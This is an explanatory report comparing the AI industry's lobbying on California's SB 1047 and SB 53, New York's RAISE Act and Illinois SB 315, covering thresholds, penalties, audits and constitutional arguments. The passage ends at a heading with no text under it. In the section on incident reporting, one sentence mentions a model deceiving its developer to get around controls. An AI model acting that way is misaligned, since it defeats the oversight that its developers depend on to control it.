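# How the AI industry reacted to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, compared with SB 1047

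## What the bills required and who lobbied on them

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text in March 2026. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though some duties in the Illinois law start a year later.

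AI developers, investors and trade associations lobbied on these bills, sometimes on opposing sides. Some opponents of SB 1047 softened their stance as the later bills became less strict, while others kept fighting. Opponents may have disliked particular terms, feared that other states would copy any law and tighten it, or rejected any restraints on AI development. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which version of a bill they were opposing. In the summer of 2025, for example, RAISE included a ban on releasing dangerous models, so a letter against the bill was partly a letter against that ban, which was removed by the following spring.

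### Four bills, six texts

The bills all use computing power to define which models they cover. The threshold is 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) over the whole of a model's training. They all target disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing a serious crime with no human supervising it, rather than everyday harms. Every version would have made the largest developers write down how they handle such risks. The bills differ in how good that plan has to be and what the state can do when it fails.

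The text Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), differs in important ways from the Legislature's July 2024 version, which companies were reading for most of that summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of a slightly earlier draft, gives the penalties and reporting deadline from that period. The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) is the equivalent analysis for SB 53. New York has two texts, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and its replacement, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Two law firm publications, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden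 (2026), give detailed accounts of the Illinois law.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as finally enacted | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or fine-tuned from one with at least 3×10^25 operations | Same, but fine-tuning counts only if it also costs over $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have spent over $100 million on compute for such models | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
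| Duties before release | Safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk; shutdown capability; risk assessment; safeguards | Same steps, to a standard of "reasonable care"; publish the protocol | Large developers publish a safety framework; all publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety protocol; record tests; put appropriate safeguards in place | As SB 53, with the framework "in detail"; large developers file a disclosure statement | As SB 53, with the framework from 2028; large developers file a disclosure statement from 2027 |
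| Ban on release | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None on safety grounds; large developers may not operate without a filed statement | None on safety grounds |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
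| Incident deadline | 72 hours (June 2024 draft) | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% (June 2024 draft) | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent threat; damages on top | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
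| Who may sue | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; no private suits | Attorney General; no private suits | Attorney General; no private suits |

Accounts of the New York law often mix its two texts because Hochul signed the bill in December as the legislature had passed it in June, with a rewrite already agreed. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the rewrite on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. A side-by-side comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) therefore still shows a $100 million compute test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records the switch to a revenue test and the tenfold cut in penalties. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues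 still described the New York law as having a compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties. The current law has no cost test, and its threshold is more than 50 casualties.

The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required developers to review their own protocols each year but did not require an outside audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, incorrectly says that New York passed an audit requirement and then quietly dropped it under industry pressure.

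### A duty to be careful and a duty to disclose

SB 1047 was a liability bill. Liability is legal responsibility for harm or lack of care, which the state or an injured party can enforce in court. SB 53 is a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents, but it does not prescribe the safety measures they take.

Suppose a developer runs a weak test of whether its new model could help someone make biological weapons. The model passes and goes on sale, and someone uses it in an attack that kills hundreds of people. Under SB 1047 as vetoed, the Attorney General could have argued that a reasonable developer would have tested more thoroughly. The court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how seriously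 the developer had investigated the risk. If the compute for training had cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million, and the court could have added damages, including punitive damages.

The same developer has probably not violated SB 53. It has complied if it published its plan, ran the test that the plan describes, made no materially false statements and reported the attack in time. The plan can be a poor one. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

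A transparency law still has force because a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. The Attorney General can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses what to promise, and a vague promise is hard to break. The enacted RAISE Act also leaves every existing right and remedy in place, so the victims in the invented case could still sue for negligence. SB 1047 would have added a specific statutory duty of care that the state's lawyers could enforce.

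SB 1047's safety standard changed in August 2024. Until then, the bill required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and a senior executive had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics took this to mean that developers would have to prove their models safe or risk jail, although the July text defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the perjury clause. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, described reasonable care as the most common standard in tort law, which covers civil wrongs. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts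 have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

### "Lighter" is not a single scale

On most rows of the table, SB 1047 is the most demanding of the three bills and SB 53 the least, but RAISE as passed in June 2025 does not fit this order. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called RAISE primarily a transparency bill, which is partly right. But the bill also required developers to put safeguards in place and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

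New York's bill would have let the state seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, while SB 53 capped penalties at $1 million. In one respect it was also harsher than SB 1047, which, as amended in August 2024, let California's Attorney General collect its main civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A developer that failed to publish its safety protocol but hurt nobody risked a fine of up to $10 million under New York's bill and, most likely, none under SB 1047. In a real disaster, SB 1047 would have been harsher, because it allowed a penalty of 10 percent of the training cost, or $100 million for a billion-dollar training run, as well as damages.

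SB 53 is narrower than the RAISE Act in some ways and broader in others. Its main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell is exempt from them. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example. RAISE as passed used spending on compute instead of revenue and would have covered such a company. But SB 53 places some duties on every developer above its computing threshold, whatever its revenue, and defines a catastrophe as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while New York's June text started at 100. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which neither version of the New York text does.

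New York's final law sets a three-day deadline for reporting incidents, similar to SB 1047's, but it applies to far fewer events. Under SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. SB 53 and the enacted RAISE Act count such a theft as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Most of the other reportable events in those two laws also involve actual harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

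The August 2024 amendments softened SB 1047 overall but brought the first outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026. Illinois has since revived outside audits in a milder form. Its auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the act, which in practice largely means following the developer's own published framework, but they do not assess the quality of that framework.

### Federal law and the Commerce Clause

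Two legal arguments come up in nearly every fight over these bills, and both concern whether a state may regulate AI models at all.

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject if Congress says so in a statute or a court finds that the two conflict. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone. The White House's December 2025 order against state AI laws relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* noted. SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it. SB 53 and the enacted RAISE Act let state agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on frontier models.

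The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long read that power as also limiting state laws, even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. They almost always strike down laws that favor in-state businesses over outsiders. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* in 1970, they uphold a law that treats both alike unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Court narrowed the doctrine's reach in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all of that pork came from other states, but the Court did not consider a large out-of-state effect enough to strike down the law.

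Frontier AI laws, as written, treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, since they apply to any developer whose model people use in the state. A challenger would therefore probably have to argue that the laws burden interstate commerce, because companies do not train one model for New York and another for Ohio, so one state's rule affects the whole country. This argument is stronger against a ban on release than against a duty to publish a document, which is one reason to consider constitutional objections to SB 1047 separately from the same objections to SB 53.

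### How a position gets on the record

In California, organizations send letters to the committee hearing a bill, and the committee's staff list them at the end of their analysis. A group can support the bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", which means it objects to the current text and names changes that would end its opposition.

In the September 2025 register for SB 53, Anthropic was among the supporters. The Chamber of Progress and four other business groups opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association were opposed unless amended. Three of these four explained their position in a joint letter, requesting, among other changes, at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Amendments could resolve an objection like that, but not an objection in principle, such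 as the view that states should not regulate model development at all. The formal label is only a rough guide to which kind of objection a group has, because a group can ask for amendments that it knows the bill's author will refuse. The committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear in that register. Their absence could mean that they were indifferent, left the lobbying to their trade associations, or negotiated in private. The evidence from New York is more scattered and comes largely from letters to the governor, lobbying disclosures and advertising records. Assembly Member Alex Bores, RAISE's main author, told Transformer that the leading AI companies had received early drafts. He said that some gave substantive replies, while others sent nothing and later spent money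 against the bill.

### The companies and their associations

The developers with the most at stake are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which are far above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes the Gemini models, and Meta for years let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Microsoft builds its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI also trains frontier models.

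Most technology companies are not frontier developers under the enacted RAISE Act. The term excludes businesses that only use, host or build products on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Yet much of the lobbying came from groups that represent such businesses or their investors.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, is the most prominent of the investors. It does not train frontier models, so the duties in these bills would fall on companies it has funded, including OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, a campaign group that opposed RAISE in the name of start-ups. Transformer found in state records that the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025.

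Member companies fund the established trade associations, whose memberships overlap heavily. TechNet represents technology companies through their chief executives and senior managers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an older, Washington-based lobby. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta have belonged to both. The Chamber of Progress, which a former Google policy executive founded, describes itself as center-left and takes money from corporate partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google. It says these partners have no vote or veto over its positions. NetChoice, an association of online businesses whose members include Google and Meta, joined the opposition in New York and Illinois.

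The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is the state's general business lobby, with thousands of members in every industry, hardly any of which will ever train a frontier model. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with several dozen companies and universities, promotes open development of AI. Its members had their own reason to worry about SB 1047, which in some circumstances would have held a developer responsible for what others did with a model after downloading and modifying it.

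The same few companies fund several of these associations, so four letters of opposition may represent far fewer than four separate constituencies. An association's letter also may not reflect the view of each member. Google and Meta took no recorded position on SB 53 in that September register, while TechNet and CCIA, to which both have belonged, were on record as opposed unless amended.

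## 2024: the campaign against SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and most of the AI industry opposed it while it was in the Assembly that summer. Companies, investors and trade associations sent letters of objection to legislators and later to Governor Newsom. The letters serve as a baseline for comparing the same organizations' reactions to the lighter bills that followed.

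Wiener amended the bill several times, so an association that complained in March was objecting to a much harsher version than one that complained in September. Many of the letters opposing the bill also mix objections to specific terms, such as the perjury clause, with objections in principle, such as the view that only Congress should regulate frontier models.

### The business coalition's spring letters

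The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) organized a joint letter dated March 26. TechNet, CCIA and five other associations co-signed it, and CCIA (2024) published it. The signers were responding to the March 20 version of the bill, which would have required a developer to consider making a "positive safety determination" before training a model. To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making a biological weapon much easier to build. It also had to account for changes that outsiders might later make to the model.

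The associations called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. They were partly right, but wrong to conclude that the bill would stop frontier training altogether. Developers who could not make the determination could still train under other rules, which the associations themselves described in their next letter, on May 8. These rules included keeping the ability to shut the model down.

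Most of the March letter concerned the bill's specific terms. The associations objected to penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, rising to 30 percent for later violations, and to certification under penalty of perjury. They disliked the proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a "know your customer" rule that would have made cloud companies collect data on clients who might be training a large model. They also objected on principle, arguing that AI safety was a federal matter, that the state should regulate high-risk uses rather than the technology, and that liability should rest with whoever intended the harm.

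Chamber of Progress (2024), writing separately in April, was more hostile. It called the safety determination "effectively impossible" to achieve and suggested that the bill's real aim was to halt the development of large models.

Wiener's April 30 amendments gave opponents little reason to change their position. He replaced the safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" defined in much the same way. The coalition's May 8 letter, which the software association SIIA (2024) co-signed and published, correctly called this "a distinction without a difference". The amendments let the Attorney General decide whether to sue, whereas the earlier text had required a lawsuit, but they also expressly allowed punitive damages.

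### Start-ups, Meta and Google

In June, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, as Politico reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that they welcomed the amendments made so far but said their core concerns remained. These included the computing threshold, which they expected to become outdated quickly, the perjury clause, and the principle of who is responsible for misuse. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the founders as placing that responsibility "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them".

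Meta wrote to Wiener the same month. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman meant that nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for. Meta's other main argument was that developers would stop releasing open models, such as its own Llama, if they might be held responsible for everything others built with them.

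This second worry explains why start-ups cared about a bill aimed at large companies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that many start-ups build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own. If the law led Meta to stop releasing Llama, they would lose access to new versions even though the law did not cover them. This is a better argument than most of those in the founders' letter. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or host open software and models, raised the same concern with Wiener on August 8. They supported the bill's goals but objected to its terms, writing that it had "significant room to be improved".

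Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. That prediction could follow from either kind of objection. The Markup also noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections.

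### Andreessen Horowitz's letter of August 2

On July 1, Wiener (2024) sent Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) a public rebuttal of what he called inaccurate and inflammatory statements about the bill. He also asked both firms for detailed proposals to improve the bill, which he said neither had provided. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, which is one of the fullest statements of the case against SB 1047. The letter is about the July version of the bill and was written two weeks before the most important amendments.

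Most of those pages deal with terms. Ramaswamy objected to:

- the certification under penalty of perjury;
- penalties of 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones;
- the duty to build in a full shutdown before training starts, which Ramaswamy thought hackers could exploit;
- a fine-tuning threshold with no minimum cost attached;
- the Frontier Model Division's power to redraw the thresholds from 2027;
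- yearly audits without agreed standards, and without protection for trade secrets against public-records requests;
- the lack of any specific protection for open models.

An ordinary redraft could have dealt with every item on this list, and the August amendments did deal with some of them.

Amendments could not have resolved some of the letter's other objections. Ramaswamy argued that the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause because its burden on interstate trade was "tremendous" and its benefit to California "essentially nil". In a16z's view, a statute aimed at AI added little because the law already bans building weapons of mass destruction and hacking computers. Ramaswamy also wrote that regulation of technology normally starts when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would regulate developers who might never sell anything. This objection applies to any law on how companies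 develop models, including one that only requires them to publish a safety plan.

The constitutional argument depends heavily on the "essentially nil" claim. Under the *Pike* test, a court that accepted that the bill would even slightly reduce the risk of a mass-casualty attack would have had a local benefit to weigh against the burden. In the letter, Ramaswamy wrote that parties acting in good faith could resolve the legal concerns, but he offered no replacement text.

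The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6, four days after a16z. Its letter criticized an outdated version of the bill. NVCA quoted the "hazardous capability" test from the spring and placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the July text used a "reasonable assurance" standard and had moved the division to another agency. Several sentences closely paraphrase the coalition's March letter. NVCA's opposition was real, since its members fund AI start-ups, but the letter is weak evidence that anyone there had studied the current text.

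### Jail, start-ups and leaving the state

Three claims came up again and again in public, and Wiener answered each of them in the July 1 letter.

The most alarming claim was the Y Combinator letter's warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, had made a similar case for a16z in June, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* added that perjury carries up to four years in California. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest but wrong prediction about a model would not count. Y Combinator's claim was false. Ramaswamy argued more carefully, conceding that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct but worrying that executives would have to swear to vague judgments, such as the size of possible harms, and might face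 prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. Their lawyers would then pad each certificate with every conceivable risk. That was a reasonable complaint about drafting, and Wiener settled it in August by deleting the perjury clause.

Opponents also said that the bill would apply to start-ups. Wiener answered that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that some start-ups had raised more than that, but a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on computing power for one model. The firm was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but it misread the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. It counted three existing models that had used that much computing power in their entire training, while the threshold applied to the computing power used to modify a model that the bill already covered.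 According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached the main threshold of 10^26 operations.

Wiener's argument about lawsuits was weaker. The July 1 letter said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic, which wanted a version of the bill to pass, read the July text as letting the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed (Anthropic 2024). Anthropic's reading must be correct, because in August Wiener limited the main penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, which would otherwise have been pointless.

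The third claim was that developers would leave California. The founders' letter assumed that companies elsewhere would be free of the burden. Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy countered that the text never mentioned doing business in California, and that courts would therefore presume that it applied only within the state. If so, the bill would burden interstate commerce much less, which would weaken a16z's Commerce Clause argument. At a Y Combinator event covered by The Markup, Wiener also recalled that people in technology had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law that never happened.

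### How Anthropic moved

Anthropic was the only major developer to specify which changes would win its support. In a "support if amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, the company said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. It made no commitment if they made only some.

Anthropic's main objection was that the state would enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew what good standards were. It said its senior staff had spent months drafting its voluntary safety policy, and that first applying the policy to a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but let them decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe then happened and a poor plan had contributed materially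 to it, the developer would share liability.

Anthropic disagreed in principle with the rest of the industry about developers' responsibility for misuse. CalChamber compared a model's developer to the maker of an engine that someone else builds into a dangerous car. Anthropic accepted that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's laptop, but argued that AI differs because developers can train a model to refuse to help, and that they therefore have a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Much of the dispute over regulating "use, not development" depends on how much developers can do about misuse. If they can do little, making them liable mostly discourages them from releasing models, whereas exempting them removes a useful incentive if they can do a lot.

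Wiener's amendments of August 15 met several of Anthropic's requests. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, limited enforcement before harm occurs, and counted fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million. Anthropic had also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, narrower whistleblower protections and the removal of the know-your-customer rule, but the amendments included none of these.

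On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic still worried about the mandatory audits and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, later said Anthropic had come out in support. That slightly overstates Amodei's position, since the letter never asked Newsom to sign.

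In the August letter, Amodei also warned about laws that require only transparency. If companies just had to publish their safety practices, he wrote, they could announce very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability for catastrophes.

### What the August amendments changed for everyone else

The amendments removed the perjury clause and the new regulator. As a rough test, if the other opponents had objected to those provisions in particular, some of them should then have changed their positions. Among the organizations whose statements appear below, only Anthropic changed its position.

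| Organization | Date of statement | Response to the amendments | Position afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | August 21 | Called the bill "substantially improved" | Benefits likely outweigh costs |
| OpenAI | August 21 | Did not mention them | Opposed; wanted federal rules |
| Meta | By August 16 | Declined to discuss them | No change announced |
| CalChamber coalition | August 23 and September 6 | Acknowledged some changes, such as on perjury | Opposed; called the bill unfixable |
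| NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and six others | August 27 | Called them good-faith changes | Opposed; objected to any regulation of model development |
| NVCA | September 12 | Did not mention them | Opposed |
| AI Alliance | Before the veto | Said its concerns from May "remain" | Asked for a veto |

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had probably seen the amended text, because his letter mentions the Board of Frontier Models, which the amendments kept, and not the division they abolished. The amendments did not change his argument that frontier models raise questions of national security and belong with federal agencies, while states could still legislate on deepfakes or bias in hiring. No other developer's objection was so purely one of principle. Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener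 Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision". Kwon had named several, but his complaint was that a state would enforce them.

Wiener also answered the argument for federal regulation by saying that Congress would not act, citing its failure to pass laws on data privacy and social media (Fortune, 2024). Amodei agreed, writing that federal law might in theory suit catastrophic risk better but that Congress seemed unlikely to move in time. Opponents pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to draft guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Wiener noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI, as Fortune (2024) noted in July. The company was therefore consistent in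 asking for federal rules, though none were close at the time.

Meta refused to comment on the amended text, and its silence is harder to interpret. A week before the amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times that Meta shared Wiener's goals but that this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The Los Angeles Times reported both the refusal and the remark in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

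The California Chamber of Commerce went furthest in opposing the bill. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on August 23, it conceded that the amendments dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It told members that developers would have to guarantee against misuse and would be "automatically liable" for harm, although the amended bill required only reasonable care. Later in the alert, it complained that "reasonable care" was too vague.

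Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated most of this to Newsom on behalf of 14 organizations, including TechNet, CCIA, NVCA and an association of land title companies. Although it claimed that these were global issues for the federal government, it said the coalition would support "doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps based on the AI Safety Institute's standards. On paper, then, the coalition rejected SB 1047 outright but was open to other state legislation.

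Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and the free-market R Street Institute, objected to SB 1047 in a letter that NetChoice (2024) published. They thanked the bill's supporters for amending it "in good faith", but objected that it still "regulates model development instead of misuse" and considered the disasters it addressed "entirely theoretical". They also complained that the amendments had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

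NVCA (2024) sent a veto request on September 12. It shares a central sentence word for word with CalChamber's two documents, about hamstringing the businesses that could protect Californians from dangerous foreign models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work, but opposed it only "as drafted". The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, continued to object to the burden on open models.

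Some of those who stayed opposed may have objected to the bill's terms rather than to its principle. The amended bill still had penalties of 10 and 30 percent, mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement, the know-your-customer rule and a 72-hour reporting deadline. The liability that worried open-model developers was narrower but remained. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who was not speaking for a company, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" for universities and open-source developers. Wiener also made the biggest concessions only two weeks before the end of the session. Amodei thought much of the opposition arose because the bill's backers had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

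The test only partly separates the opponents. OpenAI, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress gave reasons that would apply equally to a mild state law on frontier models. CalChamber rejected SB 1047 outright but left room for a different California bill. The evidence on Meta, Google and Microsoft is inconclusive.

### Supporters inside the industry

Elon Musk was the bill's most prominent supporter among the heads of AI companies. On August 26, he posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten accordingly listed xAI in favor and OpenAI, Meta and Google against. xAI would have faced the same duties as its rivals, so it is hard to argue that Musk had nothing to lose by endorsing the bill, although a newcomer can benefit from a rule that also slows larger competitors.

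Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter backing the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that year, told the news site CalMatters that companies under commercial pressure could not be trusted to follow their own procedures. He thought the bill did not go far enough.

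In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it included no licensing system. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and Hinton used to work at Google. Supporters also stressed that the large developers had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Wiener argued that a legal duty would outlast a change of management or a bad financial year, but that a voluntary promise might not.

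### The veto

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

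Both reasons resemble arguments that CalChamber had made since March, when its coalition called a size threshold both too broad and too narrow. But acting on the point about small models would require a law that covers more developers, which none of the business groups wanted.

Newsom rejected the argument OpenAI had relied on. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve or no role for California in addressing AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act, but that it would have to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. Newsom promised to work with the Legislature on a new bill in 2025 and asked several experts for advice on it, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

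## January to October 2025: SB 53 is narrowed and some opponents move

Senator Wiener's second bill began much smaller than SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only two parts, the CalCompute cluster and protections for whistleblowers. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he called these the least controversial pieces of SB 1047 and said he had planned to consider adding more once the group reported. The Senate passed this early version 37 to 0.

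The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate models. It included little about legal liability, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted. Wiener also left liability out of SB 53. He said on the podcast that SB 1047 had been a liability law, and "that didn't fly".

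### The July bill was stricter than the final law

In early July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On July 16, with his agreement, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits from 2030 and required developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would treat a model as dangerous. The committee defended the audits partly by saying that New York's RAISE Act included them, although the text New York had passed in June did not. The committee also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, citing a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

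The main opponents had already stated their positions publicly by then. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an association of the region's employers, opposed the bill outright. CalChamber and several technology associations opposed it unless it was amended.

In August, companies and advocates argued over the July 17 text, which Encode (2025) and other supporters endorsed in an August 7 letter. Objections from that month were therefore to a bill with outside audits and penalties of up to $10 million. The law Newsom signed has neither outside audits nor penalties that high.

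### OpenAI's letter of August 11

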